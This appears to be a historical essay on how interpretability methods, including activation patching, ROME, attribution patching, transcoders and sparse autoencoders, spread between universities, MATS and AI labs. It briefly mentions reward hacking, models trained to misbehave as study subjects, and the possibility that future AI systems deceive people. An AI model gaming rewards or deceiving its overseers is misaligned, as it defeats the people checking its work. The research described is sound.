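Vig and colleagues took their mathematics from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had asked how to separate a drug's direct effect from its effect through something else. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the aspirin may also affect their health. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or attention head like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total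 effect of changing "nurse" to "man" was therefore (13.1 / 0.14) − 1, or about 92.6. To measure how much of this effect went through one neuron, they kept the nurse sentence but set the neuron to the value it had for the man sentence. They found that much of the effect went through a small part of the network.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested whether a network followed a particular algorithm. They worked at Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Their test case was negation. Dancing implies moving, but "not moving" implies "not dancing", so the word "not" reverses the direction of the inference. A two-step algorithm solves every case by finding the relation between the two words and then reversing it if "not" is present. After ordinary training on such inferences,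 BERT got only 2.2% of the negated examples right, and further training raised this to 90%. The group then moved internal activations from one example to another, and on large subsets of the examples the answer changed as the algorithm predicted. They cite Vig and colleagues but share no author with them, so any influence between the groups probably came through a paper. Both studies date from April 2020, and the two groups may have developed the idea largely independently.

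Belinkov, who had worked on the gender study, carried the method into *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which he wrote with Kevin Meng and Alex Andonian at MIT and David Bau, who was by then at Northeastern. The method moved between university groups without anyone moving to a frontier lab.

Meng and colleagues asked where GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle" in the prompt, then restored one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP layers' contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

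If these layers store facts, it should be possible to change a fact by editing one of them. The group's method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k that stands for the subject goes in, and a list v that stands for the fact comes out. To store a new v, ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

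and C records how the inputs to the layer usually vary. In the simplest case, inputs have two numbers, C is the identity matrix, and W returns every input unchanged. To make the input k = (1, 0) return v = (3, 1), the formula gives Λ = (2, 1), and the new matrix has rows (3, 0) and (1, 1). It returns (3, 1) for k, as required, and still returns (0, 1) for the input (0, 1). But the input (1, 1), which overlaps with k, now returns (3, 2) instead of (1, 1). An edit can therefore spill over to related subjects, and ROME uses C to keep this to a minimum.

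On a standard test, 99.8% of ROME's edits produced the new answer, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues report a clearer advantage on harder, deliberately false facts, where other methods either failed to generalise to new wordings or changed unrelated facts. They released the code, data and an interactive notebook, so a student could repeat the experiments without joining any of the three universities. They also cite Anthropic's 2021 paper for its account of how attention heads copy information, an idea that reached the university group through that paper in about two months.

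### The indirect-object study

The sentence about John and Mary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). All five authors worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, and one, Jacob Steinhardt, was also at the University of California, Berkeley. None had worked on the earlier patching papers, so they most likely learned the method from publications.

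Wang and colleagues set out to explain a complete behaviour in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. Their explanation uses 26 of these heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence and reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the prediction. To find these connections, they refined patching into path patching, which changes what one component passes to another without changing what it passes to the rest.

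They tested whether the circuit performed the task about as well as the whole model (faithfulness), included all the important heads (completeness) and contained no unnecessary ones (minimality). The results supported the explanation but showed gaps in it. In a later note on Anthropic's site, Olah described the circuit as complex but observed that the study covered only a narrow range of sentences.

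The groups that had used patching so far did so for different reasons. Vig and colleagues were concerned about social bias, Geiger and colleagues were interested in reasoning in language, and Redwood wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

The study gave students a small public model, a task with one-word answers and a worked solution they could use to check new tools. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used this setup for these reasons. In that paper, GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the prompts right, which left enough failures to compare with the successes. The circuit is now so familiar that AI systems can describe it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main groups of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

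### Neel Nanda and attribution patching

Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge and considered a career in quantitative finance. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and counts him among its successes, he had been reading about the risks of AI for years before acting on them. He then did three internships in a year, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The internships convinced him that the danger was urgent, even though he was sceptical of longtermism, the view that the distant future should dominate our moral priorities. His concern about AI was one reason he then joined Anthropic, where he worked under Olah.

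At Anthropic, Nanda worked on attribution patching, a faster way to estimate the results of activation patching. Olah suggested that he look at gradient-based approximations. Nanda says he first came across patching in the ROME paper, which heavily inspired the project. He dates the project to February and March 2022, and ROME had appeared only that February. A university method had therefore reached a frontier lab within weeks through a paper, although none of its inventors had joined the company.

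A gradient shows how much the output measure would change if each number in an activation rose slightly. If the model behaves almost like a straight line over the distance between the corrupted value and the clean one, then

m_patched − m_corrupted ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · g

where a is the activation, g is the gradient in the corrupted run, and the dot means that the matching numbers are multiplied and the results added up. Suppose the head in the earlier example has the activation (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean run, and the gradient is (1, −0.5). The estimate is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5, whereas the actual patch raised the measure by 3.

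GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs of the model. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward run, which takes about as much compute as two forward runs. That makes it roughly 30,000 times faster.

Nanda recommends attribution patching for finding promising components, which researchers should then check with real patches. It works fairly well for a single head but badly for the whole residual stream, because a large change takes the model too far from the point where the gradient was measured. It can also overlook important components. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that when a head attends very confidently to one word, small changes barely affect it, so its gradient is close to zero even if a large change would matter.

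Attribution scores resemble the gradient-times-image maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, although Olah had wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps. The important difference is that researchers can check an attribution score by carrying out the patch.

### Independent work, grokking and TransformerLens

Nanda left Anthropic after a few months, according to 80,000 Hours, and began to work independently. His best-known paper from this period is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which he wrote with Tom Lieberum, Jess Smith and two Berkeley researchers, Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt. Grokking happens when a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts to get them right.

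Their network learnt modular addition, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The trained network had turned each number into an angle and used a rule from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

to combine the two angles. It then gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On the clock, w is 30 degrees per hour, so 9 and 5 become 270 and 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores cos(0) = 1, while 3 scores only 0.87. The network in the study used several values of w at once, which made the right answer stand out more clearly.

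Once Nanda and his co-authors understood the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier stages of training. It had been growing gradually while the network still performed poorly on new examples. The sudden improvement came when the algorithm was complete, after which training removed what remained of the memorised solution. Barez and colleagues still treat grokking as the most complete demonstration of such a measure. They also report a later explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. This explanation predicted two further effects, which experiments then confirmed. In one, a network that had grokked went back to memorising.

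The grokking paper has unusually clear evidence of where its ideas came from. It says it draws heavily on the techniques and framework of Anthropic's first two Transformer papers, which were public. Nanda also thanks Olah and his team for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but this is a specific claim about cause, so his move out of Anthropic is one of the stronger cases of someone taking a lab's methods into work with university researchers. David Bau, Martin Wattenberg and Varma are among the many people thanked for comments, so the two communities were less isolated from each other than the public quarrel might suggest.

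Nanda also wrote TransformerLens, a free library for studying language models whose weights are public. It records every activation while a model runs and lets the user replace any of them with a few lines of code, which is enough for activation patching. He has said that Anthropic's Garcon inspired its main features. Anthropic had published a description of Garcon but not the program itself, so Nanda's experience of using it probably mattered more than any paper. With TransformerLens, a student with a modest computer could do experiments on GPT-2 small that had previously required either a lab's private tools or a lot of programming.

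### Patching returns to the labs

Nanda joined DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, and later became a prominent mentor of younger researchers. In March 2024 he and three colleagues published *AtP** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of attribution patching. Lieberum, who had written about grokking with Nanda, was by then also at Google DeepMind. They found that attribution patching outperformed the other fast approximations that they tried but missed some important components, partly because of the saturated attention heads that Anthropic's team had warned about. Their improved version corrects two kinds of false negative, and they propose using it as a quick filter before full activation patching.

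This meets the test for a method that a person carried to a new group. Nanda had developed attribution patching before he arrived, and his new colleagues used it and credited him. DeepMind could still have learnt it without hiring him, because he had put a full explanation and working code online. Syed, Rager and Conmy used that public version to find whole circuits, and in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* they reported better results than all existing automated methods. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect-object study, had also commented on Nanda's draft, so personal contact may have helped even where nobody changed jobs.

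Nanda also corrected the credit for activation patching that he had given in his 2022 guide. In a later write-up, he named the gender-bias study, not the ROME paper, as the earliest example he had seen. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) cites the same study for the technique and calls it standard. The technique's many names contributed to the confusion. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as alternative names, so a student who searched for one could easily miss papers that used another.

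Some of this work also appeared at BlackboxNLP, the workshop Belinkov had helped to found. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists a 2023 BlackboxNLP paper by Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg. The paper by Syed and colleagues appeared at the workshop in 2024.

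## 2022 to 2026: Mentorship programmes as a route into labs and doctoral study

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, ran its first programme in the winter of 2021 to 2022. People join before, during or after a doctorate and spend a few months on a research project with a mentor who often works at a lab. Some then go to a lab and others to a university. Nanda did most of his mentoring at MATS while he worked at DeepMind.

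### From application to extension

MATS divides its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda. Until 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS did most of the sorting centrally. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and scored the rest against written criteria. About 600 of the highest scorers then applied to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them, and about 120 people received offers.

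On the empirical track, for people who do experiments on AI models, the score was

S = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15C

where R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and C for soft skills. Before adding these up, MATS multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it came from a neighbouring field and by 0.6 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants to an interpretability stream both score 8 out of 10 on everything, but only one has done interpretability before. That applicant's total is 8. If the other comes from a distant field, R drops to 4.8 and the total is 2.4 + 2.8 + 1.2 = 6.4. The formula therefore favours people who already do similar work, and when one of them later gets an interpretability job, some of the credit belongs to what they did before MATS.

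For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS asks all applicants to take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those on the empirical track then take one or two assessments of technical skill and research judgement, which can include three to five hours of coding. The applicants who pass rank the streams they want to join. Mentors, some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, often interview applicants or set them further tests, and then rank them too. MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide who gets an offer.

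MATS covers more than interpretability. Its 2027 cohort has seven tracks, including biosecurity and policy. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, 44% of fellows worked on interpretability, and MATS planned to reduce this to 35% the following summer. Figures for all MATS alumni therefore include many people who never worked on interpretability.

In early 2024 the main phase of MATS lasted ten weeks, which was seldom long enough to finish a paper. Fifty scholars applied for the extension that ran from April to July 2024, and MATS accepted 36. Each needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, usually a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Mentors were less involved during the extension. MATS also had research managers, who met scholars regularly and helped them plan their work and write papers. Nearly half of the group worked from a shared office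 in London, and MATS took scholars to Google DeepMind's offices there to discuss their projects with its safety researchers.

### Why a lab employee can train people the lab does not employ

MATS pays for most of what an employer would otherwise provide. Each fellow in the 2027 cohort will receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing and food. The mentor doesn't need a vacancy or a budget to take on a fellow, and the lab doesn't promise anyone a job.

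Fellows can also do useful work on public models without access to the lab's private ones. Interpretability scholars in the 2024 extension praised the free tools and tutorials, including Nanda's TransformerLens.

Mentoring mainly requires time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda says he takes on eight people roughly every six months, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He fits these six hours of meetings into one evening. He had about sixteen scholars at the time of the interview because he is bad at getting people to move on. He often doesn't read their code, but helps them decide which problem to work on, which experiment would settle a question and when to give up. Researchers call this judgement research taste. Nanda thinks it is slow to learn because finding out whether a project was a good idea may take months, but a mentor who already has it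 can share a decision in minutes.

This makes a mentor's influence hard to trace. A student who uses attribution patching will cite a paper about it, but not the conversation that persuaded them to drop a weak project. Participants do describe this influence, though. One told MATS the most valuable part was quickly absorbing experienced researchers' views of the world, including the picture of the Transformer they now used in their own research.

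### How Nanda chooses his scholars

Nanda has run his own selection process, based on a sample of each applicant's research. In August 2025, applicants to his stream spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and wrote up what they had learned. He planned to take the best 32 or so into a paid five-week online phase, in which they would prepare part-time for three weeks and then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. He would choose about eight of them, mainly based on their sprints, to spend twelve weeks in Berkeley from January 2026, where each pair would write a paper.

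Applicants didn't need a degree or any experience in the field. Nanda's scholars have ranged from undergraduates to professors, and five of the eight in an earlier 2025 cohort had done little or no mechanistic interpretability before. Others were already established, such as Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect-object study at Redwood and had several papers in the field before he became one of Nanda's scholars. Conmy now runs an applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Nanda's mentoring may have led to that job.

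Choosing people by their research makes it harder to tell how much the mentoring helped. Someone who can produce an interesting result in 12 hours without supervision might have done well anyway. A better test would compare the people Nanda only just admitted with those he only just turned away, much as Miserocchi and colleagues compared accepted and rejected conference papers. That comparison might still understate the effect of mentoring, because many of those he turns away also benefit. In one 2025 round, he helped eight to ten people who had not reached the research phase write papers, and five more found other mentors in the programme.

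Scholars are also likely to pick up Neel Nanda's priorities. In *Neel Nanda*, MATS's profile of his stream, he says he has become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to reverse engineer models. He now prefers to start from a safety problem, such as detecting deception, and use whatever tool works, even if that means just reading the model's written reasoning. People who trained with him in 2023 may therefore have left with a quite different idea of what interpretability is for than those who trained with him in 2026.

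### Two students and the transcoder

In early 2024 Nanda supervised two students, Jacob Dunefsky of Yale and Philippe Chlenski of Columbia. They worked on the MLP layers, which Anthropic's first Transformer paper had left out. In the resulting paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) set out to trace how features in one layer produce features in a later one.

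Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to this because the direction for a single feature usually mixes a huge number of neurons, and following the feature through an MLP layer means accounting for all of them. Researchers can patch a feature instead, but the result applies only to the input they tested. If they find that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, they still don't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish ones always do.

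A transcoder is a substitute for the MLP layer that is wider but has only a few features active at a time. It takes the layer's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Each row of W_enc is the direction that activates one feature (its encoder direction), and the matching column of W_dec is what that feature adds to the output (its decoder direction). The two b terms are constants that training sets. The loss is

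L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder has the same penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output for an activation rather than the activation itself.

Suppose the layer turns (2, 1) into (0, 3). An autoencoder trained on the layer's output receives (0, 3) and should return (0, 3). A transcoder receives (2, 1) and should return (0, 3). It can do this with one feature whose encoder direction is (1, 1) and whose decoder direction is (0, 1). The feature's activation is 2 + 1 = 3, and the output is 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3). The error is 0 and the penalty is 3λ. Researchers can find the feature in the output with the autoencoder, but with the transcoder they can also see what in the input activated it.

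They can then calculate how much this feature contributes directly to one in a later transcoder. The contribution is

z × (d · e)

where z is the first feature's activation, d is its decoder direction and e is the later feature's encoder direction. If e is (2, 0.5), then d · e is 0.5 and the contribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. On another input, where z is only 1, the contribution is 0.5. The number d · e depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input, and researchers can read off which features are connected in general. The activation then shows how much a connection matters in a particular sentence.

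Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two other public models, the larger of which had 1.4 billion weights. They replaced one MLP layer's output with the transcoder's or the autoencoder's version and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. With the same number of active features, transcoders did at least as well. This comparison slightly favours transcoders, because the group tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, on transcoders and then used it for both.

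The group also examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. Transcoders seem no harder to interpret than autoencoders, but the difference is too small to show that they're easier. Replacing all twelve MLP layers in GPT-2 small with transcoders did more damage, raising the average prediction loss from 3.59 to 4.23.

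To test whether the method could explain a feature nobody had looked at, they picked one at random in GPT-2 small and tried to work out what activated it without seeing any of the text. They traced its connections backwards and found features for a semicolon, a year just before it, a surname before that and, earlier still, an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the text showed that they were right. They failed on another feature, which turned out to respond to economic statistics.

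They also re-examined a circuit that other researchers had studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Much of this behaviour depends on one MLP layer. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching that with ordinary neurons took many more of them. But even the full transcoder did not quite match the original layer. The method also treats each head's attention pattern as fixed, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word over another.

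Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had already suggested the transcoder under the name "predicting future activations", and another group had called it an "MLP stretcher", but neither had explored it in detail. Dunefsky and colleagues thank Joshua Batson of Anthropic for a discussion that inspired them to try it. Nanda had the idea of using transcoders to reverse engineer features, and the students heard the name "transcoder" at MATS. The idea thus passed from Anthropic to two university students, with help from a mentor at DeepMind, without any of them having to change employer.

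The paper's procedure for finding circuits is largely based on one that Dunefsky had published with Arman Cohan in December 2023, just before the programme. This nearly meets the test for a method that a person carried to a new group, although a short collaboration is a much smaller move than a new job. Labs also adopted transcoders later, and Anthropic developed a version that works across several layers.

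AI safety grants funded the students, and Chlenski also had a US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship. Yale provided the computing. A DeepMind employee co-wrote the paper, but it does not list DeepMind as a funder.

### Where alumni went

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities.

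Alumni on a lab's safety team usually chose this category, but so did people at non-profits, so the 49% is not the share who joined labs. A commenter asked MATS for the lab figure alone but did not get one. The 49% is also a share of only those who replied, and amounts to 35 people out of about 156 alumni. The true share would be about 22% if none of the alumni who didn't reply worked or interned on alignment, and about 76% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but given who tends to answer such surveys, 49% is probably too high.

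MATS also reports that 68% of the alumni had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong, and that 78% said their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without it. The 78% includes people who said only "possibly", and few people can know what they would have done otherwise.

The extension group from spring 2024 did less well at finding lab jobs. About five months after it ended, MATS had career information from 18 of the 36 scholars. Four (22%) were pursuing a PhD, six were doing independent research and three had not found work. Most scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One person joined a lab in a technical job outside safety. The sample is small and five months is a short time to look for a job, but the result does not suggest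 that the labs were hiring everyone the programme trained.

Nanda's own scholars did better. According to 80,000 Hours, seven of the roughly 50 people he had mentored (about 14%) were working at frontier labs by 2025, all in interpretability research. Two others led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. These figures come from Nanda and count only people he selected, so they show that his stream can lead to a lab job but not how much it improves anyone's chances.

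A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that successful alumni were much more likely to take part. The survey's breakdown by employer also conflicts with its summary, so it can't be used to work out how many alumni went to labs. The answers about how MATS had helped are more useful. Respondents cited better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times. Much of the benefit therefore came from being known and trusted by people who were hiring, which can help a researcher join a lab even if they bring no research methods with them.

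In 2026, MATS stated on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. The figure does not separate labs from other employers or interpretability from other subjects.

### From the programme to a doctorate

The surveys don't name the alumni who went on to doctorates, but some answers show how research ideas could move from MATS to a university. In 2024 one person was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and was continuing research begun at MATS. Another had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a thesis project. This research may not have been about interpretability or have come from a mentor at a lab.

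Students can also influence others around them. One respondent had interested more people at their university in alignment, and their adviser was planning a course on AI safety. The motivation to work on safety that the student brought back was enough to persuade the adviser, without a new technique.

People who join in the middle of a doctorate sometimes don't come back to it. One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that they were about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic and work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Another had returned to their PhD but said that leaving for a while to do something unrelated had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor. Chlenski, by contrast, could work with Nanda and publish the result under Columbia's name.

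### Should a training programme supply the labs?

In 2024, MATS asked its scholars which organisations they wanted to see at a careers fair, and the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter who worked in AI policy found this worrying. He argued that most scholars would do more good at a government AI safety institute, at an independent evaluator such as METR or in a new organisation. He said the labs had less need of a charitable programme to train their staff because they were already popular and could pay for talent. He also argued that MATS could not treat its scholars' interests as given, because it chose both the mentors and the scholars, and different choices would produce people with different ambitions. He gave the example of the ERA fellowship, where two-thirds of the places were for governance or technical governance.

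Nanda replied that the scholars' preferences were reasonable, though he admitted he was biased as a DeepMind employee. He argued that whoever builds very powerful AI will need an excellent alignment team, that some research requires direct access to the best models, and that labs are good places for junior people to learn engineering. He added that the 44% of scholars who worked on interpretability had few options outside the labs besides Apollo Research and a few university groups. He was sceptical about inexperienced researchers founding organisations, because it is very hard to make one succeed. He was defending only moves to safety teams, and agreed it would be bad if scholars were joining teams that make models more capable.

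In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that DeepMind's own safety team is much better placed than an outsider to get an improved safety technique into Gemini, the company's main model. The team can test the technique on Gemini and knows what would make the company's engineers reject it, such as a monitor's repeated false alarms on harmless requests. This is a good reason for some safety researchers to work at labs, but it doesn't show that the labs would struggle to recruit them without MATS.

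The critic's point about selection is also hard to answer. If most willing mentors study interpretability, the programme will attract people who want to do interpretability and to work where it is done. MATS answered that it had tried to recruit more governance mentors but found few. Before summer 2023 it approached seven, and only one was interested. It did eventually move in the direction the critic wanted, and by the 2027 cohort it had separate tracks for policy, forecasting and founding organisations.

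Others were more concerned about scholars' motives. MATS asked mentors in its winter 2023–24 programme to rate how committed each scholar was to reducing the risks of AI, and the median was 8 out of 10. A second critic was not reassured, because many of the mentors had themselves chosen to work at labs and might not see that choice as a warning sign. MATS then found that mentors at labs gave 78% of their scholars a score of 6 or more, compared with 90% for the other mentors. Lab mentors might be stricter judges, or their scholars might be less committed. MATS thought both were probably true, while the critic thought the second was much more likely. The scores alone can't settle this, because the two groups of mentors rated different scholars.

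There is little evidence that many alumni went into capabilities work. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents to its 2024 survey had done so, then corrected this to 1.4%. Including two people who replied later would bring the figure to 4.1%. However, alumni who had gone into capabilities work may have been less willing to tell a safety programme about it. The survey was also too early to show whether people who join a lab for safety reasons still have the same priorities five years later.

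### Nanda's advice on leaving a doctorate

Nanda has no doctorate, and joked to 80,000 Hours that not wasting five years on one was the most important reason for his success. His more considered advice is that a PhD is a place to learn research, so there is no particular reason to finish it if a better place to learn comes along. If a serious organisation offers students a research job that they expect to go better than the PhD, he thinks they should take it. Students can often take a year's leave and return if the job disappoints them. He persuaded Joshua Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team at DeepMind, and admitted that he was biased.

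He also sees good reasons to do a PhD. A doctoral student usually has more freedom than a junior employee and may have to find a research direction without much help. He thinks this is one of the best ways to learn to set a new agenda, and that the field still needs people who can. Labs are better at teaching students to work in a large, complicated codebase, and his team often rejects otherwise promising researchers because they lack that skill.

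He thinks the choice of supervisor or manager matters more for most people than the choice between a university and a company. Famous professors are often the worst supervisors because they have no time. He advises applicants to talk privately to a professor's current students and to stay away if the students speak badly of the professor. He has recommended several university groups, including David Bau's at Northeastern and the one Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas run at Harvard.

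The advice makes sense for a student who has a good offer and wants to work at a lab, but it is worse for the university. A supervisor may spend two or three years training someone who then does their best work elsewhere, and the group loses a senior student who would have helped teach the new ones. If Nanda is right that universities are better at producing people with new agendas, the labs could also be worse off when those people leave university early.

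## 2023 to 2026: Doctoral students and postdocs join the labs' teams

Several doctoral students and postdocs joined the labs between 2023 and 2025. Papers, theses and personal pages confirm six such moves to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nanda persuaded one of the students, Joshua Engels, to leave his PhD, but most of the others finished their degrees.

| Researcher | University and field | Stage | Lab | Arrival |
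|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trenton Bricken | Harvard, systems biology | Paused his doctorate, completed it in 2025 | Anthropic | By October 2023 |
| Alex Tamkin | Stanford, computer science | Completed doctorate | Anthropic | By October 2023 |
| Jack Lindsey | Columbia, computational neuroscience | Completed doctorate | Anthropic | About spring 2024 |
| Samuel Marks | Northeastern, interpretability | Postdoc | Anthropic | By March 2025 |
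| Wes Gurnee | MIT, operations research | Completed doctorate | Anthropic | About early 2025 |
| Joshua Engels | MIT, computer science | Left doctorate early | Google DeepMind | 2025 |

Some of these start dates are only the latest possible, because researchers' pages rarely give the month they started. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) lists Anthropic as the affiliation of all 24 authors, including Bricken and Tamkin, so both had joined by October 2023.

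Bricken submitted his dissertation to Harvard in March 2025, with *Towards Monosemanticity* as its fourth chapter. In April 2024, he had described his PhD on his website as paused for the foreseeable future, so anyone relying on that page alone could have concluded that he had left early. Engels submitted a master's thesis in spring 2025.

Tom Dupré la Tour similarly joined OpenAI after a postdoc in Jack Gallant's neuroscience laboratory at Berkeley. He was the second author of *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which an OpenAI team trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

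Other researchers reached a lab through smaller organisations, so a count of direct moves from universities to labs would miss them. Turner, a co-author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, was a graduate student at Princeton, where he mapped the connections between neurons in brain tissue. He then worked at a start-up that offers this mapping to research groups, and ran a reading group on interpretability and AI risk before joining Anthropic. Stefan Heimersheim has a doctorate in astronomy from Cambridge. Sharkey and colleagues listed him at Apollo Research in January 2025. According to his profile on the website of the non-profit FAR.AI, he worked at FAR.AI until February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind.

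### Internships and residencies

Temporary stays are harder to follow, but universities sometimes announce them. LMU Munich reported in *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026) that Kaufmann, one of its doctoral students, had begun a six-month stay at Google DeepMind's London office that June. He joined the Amplified Oversight team, which studies how people can supervise very capable models, a topic close to interpretability but not part of it.

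Researchers can also spend time at a lab before starting a doctorate. During a gap year from Stanford, Hu was a research resident at Anthropic, where he studied reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. He then went through MATS, where he worked with Lee Sharkey on an interpretability method that splits a network's weights into simpler parts. He returned to Stanford for a PhD on the interpretability of language models.

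Bricken's job at Anthropic also began as a residency, and it later became permanent. Whether a placement counts as an internship or a hire therefore depends partly on whether the researcher stays.

### Why a network might need a sparse autoencoder

The method most closely associated with these hires is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features. It addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to unrelated concepts. Anthropic had built small networks to work out why this happens in *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022). The explanation, called superposition, is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are present at once.

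A layer with only two neurons can represent three features by giving them the equally spaced directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). We can read off each feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, adding up the results and treating a negative total as 0. The first feature comes out as 1 and the others as −0.5, which becomes 0, so all three readings are correct.

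If only the first two features are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads as about 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel out to (0, 0), and none of the features can be read. The arrangement works only while features are rare. That rarity is also why a method that looks for a few active features has some chance of recovering them.

### From neuroscience to language models

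Neuroscientists used a similar method long before anyone applied one to language models. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small image patterns that they could combine, a few at a time, to rebuild patches of natural photographs. The patterns they found looked like short edges at various angles, similar to those that cells in the brain's first stage of visual processing respond to. Their method, sparse coding, solves a separate optimisation problem for every image. An autoencoder replaces that optimisation with a single calculation, which makes the approach practical for billions of activations.

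In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied sparse coding to BERT. The blogger credwood writes in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that they found patterns at three levels. Some separated the meanings of an ambiguous word, some followed the form of a sentence, and others tracked connections over longer stretches of text. The blogger called this the most promising work in the area, at a time when Anthropic had published results only on toy models.

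In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders, which they had tested on artificial data and, in a first attempt, on a small language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) reported the fuller result. None of its five authors worked at a frontier lab. Hoagy Cunningham was a MATS fellow, and Sharkey was the last author.

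They trained autoencoders on small public models and found features that were easier to interpret than the directions other methods produced. They also returned to the sentence about John and Mary and identified what caused the model's answer more precisely than earlier ways of dividing up its activations had allowed. In their introduction, they give a safety reason for the work, which is that future AI systems might deceive people.

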